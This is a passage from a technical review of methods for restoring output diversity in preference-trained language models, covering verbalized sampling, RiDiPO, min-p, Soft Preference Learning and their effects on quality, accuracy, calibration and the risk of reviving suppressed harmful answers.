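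Liu and colleagues propose choosing a model separately for each question. No model was best on every question, so they trained a router, a small program that predicts which of the 18 models will have the highest coverage. The router raised coverage to 26.3%, from 23.8% for the best single model. Choosing the best model every time would have reached 33.0%. Answering took two to three times as long, mainly because the router often picked a larger model than OLMo 2 1B.

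### Judges that prefer the typical

Nearly all of these quality scores come from a language model or a reward model. If the grader shares the typicality bias that Zhang and colleagues found in preference data, it will mark unusual text down even when the text is just as good. Their reward equation shows what this does to average scores. Write $\Delta$ for the change in an average when a developer switches from direct requests to a method that widens the answers. Then

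$$\Delta r = \Delta r_{\text{true}} + \alpha\, \Delta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}$$

A collapsed model mostly gives the base model's most probable answers, so almost any method that undoes the collapse makes the last term negative. The average score then falls even if the answers are no worse.

In the example of the four equally funny coffee jokes, moving a model that has collapsed with an exponent of 5 back to the base model's proportions lowers the average of $\log \pi_{\text{ref}}$ from −0.99 to −1.28. With an $\alpha$ of 0.4, the average reward drops by about 0.12, even though the jokes are just as funny. Whole stories can differ in probability far more than these jokes do, so the penalty could be much larger for them.

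Verbalized sampling with reasoning produced the most varied poems, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet still graded them higher than those from direct prompting. This suggests that a bias toward typical text isn't the only bias affecting the scores. If it were, every measured loss in quality would overstate the real one.

Human ratings are a better test, and Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) report some in *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*. Their method has a base model and its post-trained version take turns writing the same answer. A reward model gave these joint answers almost the same score as the post-trained model's own, 5.85 against 5.93. Four expert annotators, rating quality from 1 to 5, clearly preferred the joint answers. These scored 4.04 against 2.83 on NoveltyBench, a set of open-ended requests, and 3.83 against 3.44 on requests from WildChat, a collection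 of real conversations. The annotators also agreed well with one another about quality.

So the reward model's scores did not reflect a difference that people noticed, in the direction that typicality bias would predict. But the gap is suspiciously large. The ordinary Llama 3 8B assistant had a reward score of 7.62 in the team's pilot test and 5.93 in the human comparison. The prompts differed, but the human study may also have used a weaker configuration of the assistant, such as one with a higher temperature. If so, the annotators were comparing the new method with a weaker assistant than anyone would deploy.

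### Counting only the answers that work

In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) count variety only among answers that meet a quality standard, because they see no value in variety among useless answers. They call this measure effective semantic diversity.

Their main test uses computer programs, which can be evaluated by running them, without a judge. They removed the goals from 108 competition problems, leaving a description of the input and an instruction to write some function that processes it. Each model wrote 32 programs per problem. A program counted as valid if it ran on every test input without an error and returned something. Two programs counted as the same if they returned the same outputs on all the tests, even if their code differed.

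Suppose a base model and an assistant each write 32 programs. The base model produces 8 that run, and 7 of those do different things, while the assistant produces 28 that run, and 14 of those do different things. The base model's working programs are more varied (88% are distinct, compared with 50%), but the assistant gives the user twice as many distinct working programs.

Those numbers are invented, but the real results follow the same pattern. The table gives the change in diversity as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread. A value above 0.8 or below -0.8 counts as large. The stories were answers to 100 creative-writing prompts.

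| Change of model | Task | Diversity, ignoring quality | Effective diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base to preference-trained | Programs | −2.29 | +1.29 |
| Fine-tuned to preference-trained | Programs | −1.86 | +0.77 |
| Base to preference-trained | Stories | −4.58 | +1.53 |
| Fine-tuned to preference-trained | Stories | −2.39 | +1.54 |

When Shypula and colleagues measured diversity without considering quality, base models ranked as the most varied and preference-trained models as the least, but counting quality reversed the order. Preference training still caused repetition, and among valid programs alone, preference-trained models produced more duplicates than fine-tuned ones (d = −1.31). They ranked first when quality counted because many more of their programs ran.

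This is strong evidence against using a base model's raw diversity score as the target for restoration, since much of that diversity consists of failures, but it is weaker evidence that nothing was lost. If bad answers take little compute to generate and a program can filter them out, as with synthetic data, a developer can draw more samples from the more varied model and keep the ones that work.

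The standard for a valid program is also very low, because a function that runs may still be pointless. One of the paper's two formulas counts a working program and a broken one as different, so if half of a model's 32 programs crashed and the other half all did the same thing, 52% of the pairs would count as diverse.

The story results again depend on a judge, GPT-4.1-mini, which rated both the quality of each story and the similarity of each pair. The formula for a pair's diversity score multiplies the two quality ratings together. If the judge marked every unusual story down by 10%, the score for a pair of unusual stories would fall by 19%, which would favour the more conventional model.

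### Retraining with matched pairs

If a base model's variety is mostly lost in failures, one remedy is to keep its ideas and repair the writing. Samuel, Chang and Iyyer (2026), in *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment*, do this with a method called REDIPO in the paper and RiDiPO in its code release. It builds new training data for DPO in these steps:

1. The base model and the assistant each answer an open-ended request 16 times.
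2. The assistant rewrites each of the base model's answers in its own style, keeping the subject.
3. Filters remove unsafe answers and any that score more than 15% below the assistant's average on a reward model.
4. Each remaining answer gets a distinctness score, which is one minus its similarity to the closest other answer.
5. The program pairs answers with similar reward scores and marks the more distinct one as preferred. It keeps the quarter of pairs with the largest difference in distinctness.

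Ordinary DPO on these pairs then teaches the assistant to prefer the less repetitive of two answers of about the same quality. The matching also helps with biased graders. If a reward model underrates unusual text, an unusual answer has to be more useful than a typical one to get the same score, so the unusual answers that training favours should deserve the preference. However, the filter in step 3 discards some good unusual answers because the reward model scores them too low.

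Samuel and colleagues tested three small models. The table shows how many of ten answers to the same request were distinct, along with scores on two general tests of quality. In MT-Bench, a model grades answers to 80 multi-turn questions on a scale of 1 to 10. IFEval checks whether answers obey instructions such as a length limit.

| Model | Distinct answers: base | Before | After | MT-Bench, before and after | IFEval, before and after |
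|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 8.8 | 2.6 | 6.0 | 7.45, 7.04 | 81.7%, 81.2% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 8.2 | 5.6 | 7.4 | 6.92, 6.96 | 82.3%, 84.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.8 | 5.2 | 7.4 | 6.48, 6.59 | 74.3%, 68.4% |

The method closed between 55% and 72% of the gap to the base model. Two of the six quality scores fell noticeably, Qwen's on MT-Bench and Llama's on IFEval, though the margins of error overlap in both cases. When the team chose pairs at random on OLMo, the number of distinct answers dropped back to 5.8, so most of the gain comes from the preference for distinctness. Without the rewriting step, the number of distinct answers was 6.6.

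DDPO, a competing method, gives more weight to training examples whose preferred answer is unusual. Qwen3-4B trained with DDPO on human-written stories produced more distinct answers than the same model trained with RiDiPO on the same prompts (6.8 against 5.9). But it scored 5.29 on MT-Bench, slightly below the untuned base model's 5.48 and well below RiDiPO's 7.38.

The general tests, MT-Bench and IFEval, show that the assistant kept most of its other skills. They don't show whether the varied answers were good, because they use different requests from the open-ended ones that produced those answers. For the open-ended requests, Samuel and colleagues report only how many answers were distinct. The rewriting step also sometimes lost the original subject. In a check of 30 rewritten answers per model, Qwen kept it at least partly in only 70%.

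RiDiPO requires no extra computation after training, and each training run took at most about five hours on a single graphics card. Each result comes from one run, and all the runs used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that adjusts only a small set of added weights.

### Changing how the software picks words

Min-p sampling is far easier still to implement, since it changes only one rule in the decoding software. It discards every token whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely token's. With a fraction of 0.1, if the most likely token has a probability of 0.95, the rule discards anything below 0.095, which leaves only that token. At the start of a story, where the most likely token might have a probability of 0.05, everything above 0.005 stays. This is meant to let users raise the temperature without getting absurd words where only one continuation makes sense.

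Researchers disagree about whether min-p works. Nguyen and colleagues, who introduced the method in *Turning Up the Heat* (2024), claimed that it improves both quality and diversity. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, reanalysed the human ratings from that paper and found no advantage over older methods in quality, diversity or the balance between them. They also found that min-p's lead on standard benchmarks disappeared when every method got the same amount of tuning.

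Wang and colleagues include a small comparison with min-p in their work on joint writing. Their best version decides at each word boundary which model goes next:

1. If the assistant's likeliest next token is punctuation or formatting, the assistant writes it.
2. Otherwise, if the base model's likeliest token has a probability below a chosen threshold, the base model writes the next word.
3. In all other cases the assistant writes it.

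A low top probability suggests that many continuations are plausible, so the base model selects the continuation at those points. The assistant always writes the first token, and the answer can end only where ending is the assistant's most likely continuation. With a higher threshold, the base model writes more of the text and the output is more varied.

In the comparison, Llama 3.1 70B answered Jiang and colleagues' open-ended requests. Wang and colleagues set the threshold so that the joint answers had the same average reward as min-p's answers. Similarity was below 0.6 for 15% of the pairs of joint answers, compared with 8% for min-p and 5% for top-p, which keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a set total. This doesn't settle the argument about min-p, because Wang and colleagues matched only their own method to min-p's quality.

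Across all their tests, Wang and colleagues varied each method's settings and measured the area under the curve of quality against diversity. Joint writing scored 0.403 and the best earlier method 0.261. The choice of rule made only a small difference on NoveltyBench, where the best rule scored 0.474 and tossing a weighted coin to pick the model scored 0.451. Wang and colleagues stress that random switching mostly varies the wording, and it contributed nothing to the best results on one measure of meaning. But averaged over all the measures of meaning, it scored 0.409, more than the 0.397 of a rule based on the base model's probabilities alone. Much of the benefit seems to come from involving a base model at all.

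The method requires running two models. On one graphics card, this increased the time per answer from 9.8 to 22.9 seconds and nearly doubled memory use, from 15.1 to 29.2 gibibytes. At high thresholds, answers also tend to stop too early. Software can detect the short ones and start again, but this takes more time. The method also needs the weights of both models, and a model without safety training generates part of every answer.

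## What variety costs in accuracy and consistency

A wrong date can mislead someone who has no reason to check it, while a dull story does little harm. How much reliability a model loses by giving more varied answers depends partly on which of three properties people mean by the word. An accurate model gives right answers, a consistent model gives the same answer when someone asks again, and a calibrated model gives probabilities that match how often it is right, so about 70% of the answers it rates at 70% are correct.

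A model can be accurate, consistent or well calibrated without being the other two. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia 100 times, answers Sydney every time and puts the probability at 99%. It is perfectly consistent, always wrong and badly overconfident. A second model answers Canberra 70 times and Sydney 30 times. Two of its answers agree only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), so a consistency test would rank it below the first model, even though it is usually right.

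Variety reduces consistency by definition, unless only the wording varies. Its effect on accuracy and calibration has to be measured, and it depends a good deal on how people use the varied answers.

### Verbalized sampling and facts

Zhang and colleagues claim that verbalized sampling increases variety "without sacrificing factual accuracy and safety". One of their tests used 40 easy questions with at least 20 right answers each, such as "Name a US state". Each of eight models gave 100 answers to every question, and the list-based methods produced 20 answers per reply. They measured coverage, the share of known right answers that appeared at least once, and precision, the share of the 100 answers that were right.

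| Way of asking | Coverage | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| One at a time, in one conversation | 0.51 | 0.96 |
| Plain list | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| Verbalized sampling | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| Verbalized sampling, reasoning first | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| Verbalized sampling over several turns | 0.71 | 0.96 |

Direct requests had perfect precision because the model repeated a few easy answers. Their coverage was 0.10, or two right answers on a question that has 20. Verbalized sampling found more than six times as many, and about 4% of its answers were wrong. The plain list, which didn't ask for probabilities, had the same precision, so the errors seem to come from asking for many different answers. Asking for probabilities raised coverage slightly without lowering precision.

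On these questions, which needed no reasoning or specialist knowledge, verbalized sampling gave wrong answers nearly 4% of the time. The scores of the individual models imply a rate of about 0.5% for direct requests, so errors rose roughly sevenfold. This matters little to someone who can remove wrong answers from a long list, but more to a user who gets one answer drawn at random. The result shows a small loss of accuracy in return for a large gain in coverage, so "without sacrificing" is too strong.

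Some of the loss may come from the length of the lists. If a question has only a few more than 20 right answers, a model that writes 20 at a time can easily run out of the ones it knows and have to repeat itself or guess. The loss also varied by model, with Gemini 2.5 Flash falling from 0.97 to 0.96 and Qwen3-235B from 1.00 to 0.95.

The other test, in an appendix, used 300 SimpleQA questions, 30 from each of ten subject areas, each with a single right answer. Nine models gave five answers to each question, and GPT-4.1 compared them with the official answers. Zhang and colleagues recorded how often the top answer was right and how often at least one of the five was right. The top answer was the one with the highest stated probability, or the first one if there were no probabilities.

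| Way of asking | Top answer right | At least one of five right |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 31.0% | 43.0% |
| Direct request, reasoning first | 34.2% | 47.3% |
| Plain list | 31.3% | 43.8% |
| One at a time, in one conversation | 32.3% | 45.2% |
| Verbalized sampling | 32.9% | 44.8% |
| Verbalized sampling, reasoning first | 34.8% | 48.5% |
| Verbalized sampling over several turns | 33.5% | 47.0% |

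By this measure, verbalized sampling did not reduce accuracy on average. But the test scores only the top answer, and a user would get the variety from a random draw among the answers. Suppose the model offers five different candidates with stated probabilities of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05, and the first is right. The test always counts this as a success. A weighted draw would give the user the right answer 60% of the time, and a draw with equal chances only 20%. The test therefore supports only the claim that asking for several answers with probabilities doesn't make a model's best guess worse. Software that always picks the best guess can use the format without losing accuracy on average, but it gives up the variety.

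The averages also don't show that Qwen3-235B did worse with verbalized sampling. Its top answer was right 38.1% of the time, compared with 41.6% for direct requests, a difference that could easily be chance with 300 questions. The share of questions for which at least one of its five answers was right fell from 60.3% to 49.8%, which is harder to attribute to chance. Across all nine models, five candidates from verbalized sampling included the right answer barely more often than five direct requests did, so asking for variety when a model doesn't know a fact mostly produces other wrong guesses.

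For a request such as rolling a die, accuracy means getting the frequencies right. When Zhang and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro directly for 600 rolls, 297 were fours, where a fair die would give about 100. Verbalized sampling, with five rolls per reply, came much closer to equal frequencies. Asking for a plain list of five rolls produced five of the numbers 117 to 120 times each and the sixth only three times. These counts suggest that nearly all 120 lists contained the same five numbers once each, which is practically impossible with fair dice. Rolls within a list can depend on one another even when the overall frequencies look random.

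### Voting and checking

Varied answers can make a system more accurate if something combines them. The simplest method is a vote. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time, and its errors on separate attempts are independent. The majority of five attempts is right if at least three of them are:

$$\binom{5}{3}\,0.8^3\,0.2^2 + \binom{5}{4}\,0.8^4\,0.2 + 0.8^5 \approx 0.942$$

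Voting across the five attempts raises accuracy from 80% to 94%. All of that gain depends on variety, because the attempts would be identical at a temperature of zero.

Errors on separate attempts are rarely independent, though, because a model that has learned something false will tend to repeat it. An average of 80% can come from very different patterns, and the vote helps much less with some of them:

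| How often one attempt is right | Average, one attempt | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| 80% on every question | 80% | 94% |
| 100% on half the questions, 60% on the rest | 80% | 84% |
| 95% on three-quarters, 35% on the rest | 80% | 81% |
| 100% on four-fifths, never on the rest | 80% | 80% |

In the third row, voting lowers accuracy on the hard questions from 35% to 24% because most attempts agree on the wrong answer. Asking five different models would help if they failed on different questions, but models that get a question wrong often choose the same wrong answer. Voting works better when a question has many possible wrong answers. If 40% of attempts are right and the rest are spread across different wrong answers, the right answer can still be the most common one.

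Where answers can be checked, checking is better than voting because one right attempt is enough. For example, a program can run code against tests. With the independent 80% model, at least one of five attempts would be right 99.97% of the time. Voting works best when right answers repeat and wrong ones vary, but repeated answers don't help when each one is checked.

Training on varied output can also raise accuracy. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each write 1,000 competition maths questions, had Qwen3-32B solve them, and fine-tuned three small Qwen models on the results. Average accuracy on three maths benchmarks was 32.8% before training. It fell to 30.6% with questions from direct requests, but rose to 34.3% with questions generated as a plain list and 36.1% with questions from verbalized sampling.

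### Soft Preference Learning

A developer who plans to sample many attempts might want a model that varies more to begin with. Slocum and colleagues designed Soft Preference Learning partly for this purpose. It changes the KL penalty in preference training, which combines two quantities:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = H(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - H(\pi)$$

The entropy $H(\pi)$ is higher when the model spreads its probability over more answers. The cross-entropy $H(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}})$ is higher when the model favours answers that are improbable under the reference model. Ordinary preference training gives both the same weight, $\beta$, so a developer who lowers $\beta$ to let the raters' preferences count for more also lowers the reward for variety. Soft Preference Learning gives entropy a weight of its own, $\eta$, and maximises

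$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] + \eta\, H(\pi) - \beta\, H(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

In the exact solution, each answer's probability is proportional to its probability under ordinary preference training raised to the power $\beta/\eta$, so $\eta/\beta$ acts as a temperature for complete answers. In the example of the 60–40 split among raters, with $\beta$ at 0.1, ordinary training leads towards giving answer A 98% of the time, or odds of about 58 to 1. With $\eta$ at 0.2, the odds fall to their square root, 7.6 to 1, and the model gives A 88% of the time. With $\eta$ at 1, it gives A 60% of the time, which matches the raters.

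Unlike ordinary temperature, this never changes the ranking of complete answers, so the best one stays the most likely. In practice, Slocum and colleagues found that quality fell as they approached full proportionality, perhaps partly because of noise in the preference data.

#### Chat

To test Soft Preference Learning on chat, researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on the HH-RLHF preference data and generated 16 answers to each of 500 requests. They plotted each of three measures of quality against each of three measures of diversity, for nine comparisons. Soft Preference Learning had a better trade-off than DPO with a raised temperature in all nine. When they added min-p, top-p and a similar filter called top-k, it beat every other method in six of the nine.

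The varied answers still contained errors. In one sample, with $\eta/\beta$ at 2, the model discussed whether class divides people more than nationality does and included a garbled quotation attributed to the writer Frantz Fanon. The quotation had a page number but may well be invented. The political test that produced this sample scored only how strongly each answer agreed with the test's statement, so a false quotation would not have counted against it.

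#### Mathematics

For mathematics, Slocum and colleagues sampled 128 attempts at each problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt was right. This assumes a perfect checker. They sorted problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths questions, by how many attempts another Mistral model needed to solve them. These are the results with $\eta/\beta$ at 1.1:

| Problems | One attempt, DPO | One attempt, Soft Preference Learning | 128 attempts, DPO | 128 attempts, Soft Preference Learning |
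|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 34.2% | 24.3% | 98.8% | 98.4% |
| Medium | 9.0% | 5.8% | 85.3% | 81.1% |
| Hard | 1.4% | 1.2% | 48.8% | 58.3% |

The more varied model is less likely to give a right answer on a single attempt at every level of difficulty. Its accuracy on easy problems is ten percentage points lower, a far larger drop than verbalized sampling caused in either of its tests. With 128 attempts and a reliable checker, however, the more varied model solves about ten percentage points more of the hard problems.

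An example shows how the model could solve more hard problems although its average attempt was slightly worse. Suppose a model solves one hard problem on 3% of attempts and never solves another. Its average is 1.5%, and with 128 attempts at each problem it has a 98% chance of solving the first and no chance of solving the second, so on average it solves 49% of the problems. A more varied model that solves each on 1.25% of attempts has a lower average but an 80% chance of solving each problem. Variety helps here by giving up some successes on a problem that has plenty and adding some on a problem that has almost none. It also reduces the number of attempts that repeat an earlier answer. With DPO, 30% to 40% of the final answers among 128 attempts were repeats, and Soft Preference Learning produced 17% more distinct answers on GSM8K.

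DPO at a temperature of 1.1 solved 54.1% of the hard problems, achieving more than half of this gain without new training. Too much variety reduced accuracy, since Soft Preference Learning with $\eta/\beta$ at 1.2 solved only 43.1%, fewer than ordinary DPO. When Slocum and colleagues added min-p sampling to both methods, DPO did better on the hard GSM8K problems and Soft Preference Learning did better on the hard problems in MATH, a more difficult set. The hard problems were only part of a sample of 200, so a ten-point difference may come from a few problems.

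#### Calibration

Slocum and colleagues tested calibration on multiple-choice questions from two benchmarks, TruthfulQA and MMLU. Calibration was worse after DPO than before preference training, but Soft Preference Learning with a higher $\eta/\beta$ improved it, with about the same accuracy.

This is expected, because flattening an overconfident model's probabilities lowers its confidence without changing which option ranks first. It also isn't an advantage specific to the method, because a multiple-choice answer is a single letter, and for a single token, raising the temperature does much the same thing without retraining.

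Drawing factual answers at random can lower accuracy even when a model is well calibrated. Suppose a calibrated model gives its preferred answer to each yes-or-no question a probability of 70%, and is right 70% of the time. Software that always picks the preferred answer will also be right 70% of the time, while software that draws answers in proportion to their probabilities will be right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). A researcher simulating a survey needs random draws, but someone with a factual question is better off with the preferred answer and a note that it has a 70% chance of being right.

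### Why wider sampling lets errors in

The drop in single-attempt accuracy suggests that wider sampling brings in bad answers along with good ones. In *Sampling More, Getting Less*, Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) attribute this to miscalibrated token probabilities. They define two kinds of calibration, both distinct from the match between confidence and accuracy. A model has good order calibration if every token that can lead to a valid answer is more probable than every token that can't. It has good shape calibration if each token's probability is proportional to the number of valid answers that begin with it.

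In one experiment, Qwen3.5-35B began a very short story with "In" and was forced to continue with tokens from different places in its ranking. A judge model scored the results from 1 to 10. The most probable token led to a story set "In 2045", which scored 10. The token at rank 201 gave "In Obsidian City", which also scored 10, but the one at rank 208 gave the misspelling "Ineeded", which scored 7. The token at rank 507 gave "Inebriated", which scored 10, while the one at rank 508 was in Chinese characters and led to a score of 5. Cutoff rules such as top-p and min-p can't keep "Inebriated" without also keeping the higher-ranked "Ineeded".

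Small losses at each step multiply over a whole answer. If a cutoff strict enough to exclude errors also discards 20% of the valid continuations at each of ten steps, only 11% of the valid answers can still be generated. A loose cutoff with a 1% chance of a bad token at each of 100 steps spoils 63% of answers. Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove that any cutoff rule that keeps answers valid must lose valid alternatives exponentially fast as more steps mix good and bad tokens in this way.

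Poor shape calibration causes trouble even when the order of tokens is right. Asked to name a random US state, the Llama 3.1 8B assistant ranked all the valid tokens above the invalid ones. A cutoff set to the exact number of valid tokens at each step therefore allowed both perfect validity and diversity. Standard methods did worse because no fixed rule could find where the valid tokens ended. In a harder task, which required random numbers whose sum stayed below a limit, even the exact cutoff fell short, so the order was wrong too.

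To estimate how much variety the bad ordering removes, the team replaced the cutoff in the first two steps of each answer with a filter that kept only the tokens their judge had marked as valid. Embedding diversity was 0.40 with this filter, compared with 0.33 for top-k, 0.29 for min-p and 0.25 for top-p. The spread around each average was about 0.11 to 0.15, so these gaps are suggestive at best. Larger models separated good tokens from bad ones only slightly better than smaller ones.

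These results explain why changing the decoding settings is a poor way to get varied answers that are also right. They don't show that variety must reduce accuracy, because the proof covers only rules that cut off a ranked list. Verbalized sampling changes the request and Soft Preference Learning changes the model, so both change the ranking. The evidence about factual accuracy is also indirect. The open-ended tests used requests such as stories, poems and jokes, and the judge mostly assessed grammar, sense and relevance, agreeing with human labels about 81% of the time. The diagnosis doesn't identify a cause either, because any lack of variety would appear in the token probabilities, whatever produced it. Banayeeanzade and colleagues leave open which stage of training produces the problem.

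### Models that vary too much

More variety improves a model only if it has too little. Skobelev and colleagues found most of their small models too uniform on opinion surveys. They compared models with people using a ratio, which is above 1 when two of a model's answers match more often than two people's do (too uniform) and below 1 when they match less often (too varied). On CodeNet, a collection of programs people wrote to solve set problems, they measured how similar the programs' structures were instead of looking for exact matches. Both Gemma models were too uniform and both Qwen models were too varied, with ratios from 0.74 to 1.64.

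Some of the extra variety in the Qwen programs may come from mistakes. The human programs had all been accepted as correct, whereas the models' programs only had to be valid Python. A wrong program can have a structure that no working solution shares, and this measure would count that as variety. A method that always widens the output would move the Qwen models further from human programmers.

Fine-tuning on human answers moved the ratios towards 1, whether they started above or below it. In the surveys, all four models were within 10% of the human level after about 3,000 examples. Less training could move a model further from the human level. Qwen3.5-2B began close to that level, but on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, its ratio rose to 2.22 early in training before falling back towards 1.

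The theory behind this result also shows what a good match in variety can miss. Let $C$ be the chance that two independent answers coincide, $p$ the distribution of human answers and $q$ the model's. Skobelev and colleagues prove that

$$|C(p) - C(q)| \le \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)}$$

A model that imitates people well enough will have about the right amount of variety. For example, if two people give the same answer 40% of the time and the divergence between the model's answers and people's is 0.01, two of the model's answers must match between 30% and 50% of the time. But a model can have the right amount of variety without imitating people well. If 70% of people answer yes to a survey question and the model answers yes only 30% of the time, two people's answers match 58% of the time, and so do two of the model's. The ratio of the two match rates is exactly 1, even though the model has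 reversed the majority and minority answers.

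## Why restoring variety might bring back suppressed behaviour

The training that leaves a model with a single coffee joke also makes it less likely to insult people, invent facts or explain how to build a weapon. Base models sometimes do each of these because their training text contains examples. A method that restores the base model's variety of jokes might therefore also bring back its insults, fabrications and dangerous advice.

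In theory, preference training never removes an answer completely, because its exact solution multiplies the base model's probability for each answer by a positive number. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves this and counts it as a benefit, because a model then can't collapse onto a single answer. Harmful answers also remain possible, but their probability may be too small to matter, so the danger depends on how much each method of restoring variety raises it.

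### Several ways to widen one distribution

In the formula that Zhang and colleagues derived, the exponent $\gamma$ exaggerates the base model's preferences, and a separate reward term favours better answers. Methods for restoring variety differ in which of the two they weaken. The following illustration uses invented numbers, not figures from any study, and reduces the problem to two whole answers, one harmful and one safe. If $\Delta$ is how much more reward the safe answer earns, the trained model's odds of giving the harmful one are

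$$\frac{\pi(\text{harmful})}{\pi(\text{safe})} = \left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{harmful})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{safe})}\right)^{\gamma} e^{-\Delta/\beta}$$

If the base model gives the harmful answer one time in five, the odds of a harmful answer are 1:4. With $\gamma = 1.5$ and $\Delta/\beta = 8$, training reduces those odds to $0.25^{1.5} \times e^{-8}$, or about 0.00004, which is roughly one harmful answer in 24,000. The last column of the table repeats the calculation for a base model whose odds of a harmful answer are 4:1.

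| Change to the trained model | Harmful odds, base 1:4 | Harmful odds, base 4:1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00004 | 0.0027 |
| Remove the typicality bias (γ = 1) | 0.00008 | 0.0013 |
| Raise the temperature to 1.5 | 0.0012 | 0.019 |
| Raise the temperature to 2 | 0.0065 | 0.052 |
| Retrain with β doubled | 0.0032 | 0.10 |
| Take 10% of answers from the base model | 0.020 | 0.090 |

Removing the typicality bias doubles the odds of a harmful answer in the first column, but they stay tiny because the reward term doesn't change. Doubling the temperature takes the square root of the odds, which weakens the reward term along with the bias, and harmful answers become about 150 times as likely. Doubling $\beta$ does something similar, since it lowers $\gamma$ to 1.25 and halves the effect of the reward.

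The fairest comparison is between removing the bias and raising the temperature to 1.5, because both return equally good answers to exactly the base model's proportions. A set of equally funny jokes would therefore get the same diversity score with either method, but the harmful answer is 14 times as likely at the higher temperature as it is with the bias removed.

Temperature in the table applies to whole answers, as it does in Soft Preference Learning. Slocum and colleagues used the equivalent of a temperature of 1.1 in their maths tests of that method. That would raise the odds of a harmful answer only to about 0.0001. Ordinary temperature applies to individual tokens, but it changes the odds of a refusal in the same way if the first token determines whether the model refuses.

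In the last column, removing the typicality bias makes the model safer. When the harmful answer is the more typical one, the bias favours it and counteracts the reward. This could happen with a popular health myth, or with a stereotype that appears more often in the training text than any correction. Karouzos and colleagues report a result of this kind on TruthfulQA, whose questions target common misconceptions. Taking a majority vote over 16 answers lowered accuracy for every model they tested, which they attribute to the models converging on the misconception.

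Mixing in base-model answers is the riskiest change in the first column because it sets a minimum rate of harmful answers that safety training the assistant cannot lower. If 10% of answers come from a base model that is harmful 20% of the time, at least 2% of all answers are harmful. A filter that caught 95% of the base model's harmful answers and had the assistant reply instead would lower this minimum to about 0.1%. Samuel and colleagues include such a filter when they build training data from base-model answers.

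This arithmetic doesn't apply when the two models write one answer together. In Wang and colleagues' method, the assistant always writes the first token, so it may begin a refusal that the base model then continues. But the base model contributes words to most answers rather than one in ten, and a few words can change what a sentence recommends.

Some newer training methods increase variety without aiming for the base model's distribution. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen et al., 2026) shows that the usual training objective can concentrate a model on a few answers even when many earn equal rewards. The paper proposes an alternative meant to cover all the high-reward answers. This would not make harmful answers more likely as long as the reward measures harm and scores them low. A reward for correct maths doesn't measure harm, so it wouldn't provide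 that safeguard.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes dividing the reward for each outcome by that outcome's current probability, which gives rare outcomes larger rewards. The model then gives answers in proportion to their original rewards. This could be less safe than the exponential formula, because a harmful answer that received a hundredth of the safe answer's reward would appear about 1% of the time. A developer using the method would have to make sure that harmful answers receive rewards very close to zero.

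### Asking for a wider distribution

Verbalized sampling does not change the model's weights, so $\gamma$, $\beta$ and everything the model learned about harm stay the same. The training formula applies to lists as well as single answers, but the result depends on how heavily the formula penalises a list with one bad item.

Suppose a base model filled a list of five by drawing each item from the distribution in which 20% of answers are harmful. About 67% of lists would contain a harmful item, or odds of about 2. If the penalty for such a list is the same as for a single harmful answer, the formula puts the trained model's odds at about 0.001. If the penalty shrinks to a fifth because the other four items are fine, the odds are about 0.6, and more than a third of lists would contain a harmful item.

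Safety training mostly covers ordinary requests, and the formula can't show which of these cases is closer to what a model learns about lists with tags and probabilities. The model may also refuse to write any list. If it is asked for five ways to poison someone, its most likely reply could well be a single refusal.

The proof behind verbalized sampling also leaves open whether restoring variety brings back suppressed behaviour. Zhang and colleagues assume that the model has collapsed to giving the same reply every time. They then construct a reply that lists every possible answer, including harmful ones, along with each answer's base-model probability. If a real model did this perfectly for the request in the example, it would give the harmful answer 20% of the time, the same rate as before safety training. But real prompts ask for only about five answers, and a trained model might never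 write the reply that the proof constructs.

Harmful replies are rare in a well-trained model, so asking for answers from the tails of the distribution could produce them, though the tails also contain many answers that are odd but harmless. When Zhang and colleagues used verbalized sampling to ask for stories about a bear, one result was about a tax accountant called Bernard who commutes through Seattle in a modified SUV.

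In one experiment by Zhang and colleagues, verbalized sampling did bring back behaviour that assistants rarely show. One model played a person, and another tried to persuade that person to donate to Save the Children. In their example of direct prompting, the simulated person soon felt comfortable giving about $5. With verbalized sampling, the person said they couldn't afford it, offered ten cents, and then decided to keep the full $2 payment for groceries. Across the models tested, verbalized sampling moved the pattern of donations closer to that of real people in the same situation.

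The researchers wanted this reluctance to return, because real people often say no. Its return also shows that the method can restore less agreeable replies, not just a wider choice of agreeable ones. Someone who asked for a realistic range of comments about a minority group might likewise get abuse, since some real people would write it.

### Are the recovered answers equally good?

The typicality argument explains mode collapse only among answers that are about equally useful. Zhang and colleagues allow these answers' true rewards to differ a little, and they suggest considering only meaningful answers, because a well-trained model rarely gives nonsensical or wrong ones.

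This assumption is reasonable for jokes about coffee but much less safe for jokes about a nationality, where two jokes can be equally funny even though one is a slur. If the true reward measures only humour, both jokes belong to the set of equally good responses, and restoring the base model's proportions brings back the slur. If it also measures offence, the slur falls outside the set and the reward term continues to suppress it. So we can't tell from this argument whether restoring variety is safe until someone decides what counts as equally good.

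Zhang and colleagues' measurement of the bias has the same gap, because they matched the HelpSteer answers for correctness but not for harm. An accurate explanation of how to make a toxic gas and an accurate warning about it could get the same correctness score. If raters found the warning more helpful, and it was also the more typical answer, the regression would attribute some of that preference to typicality.

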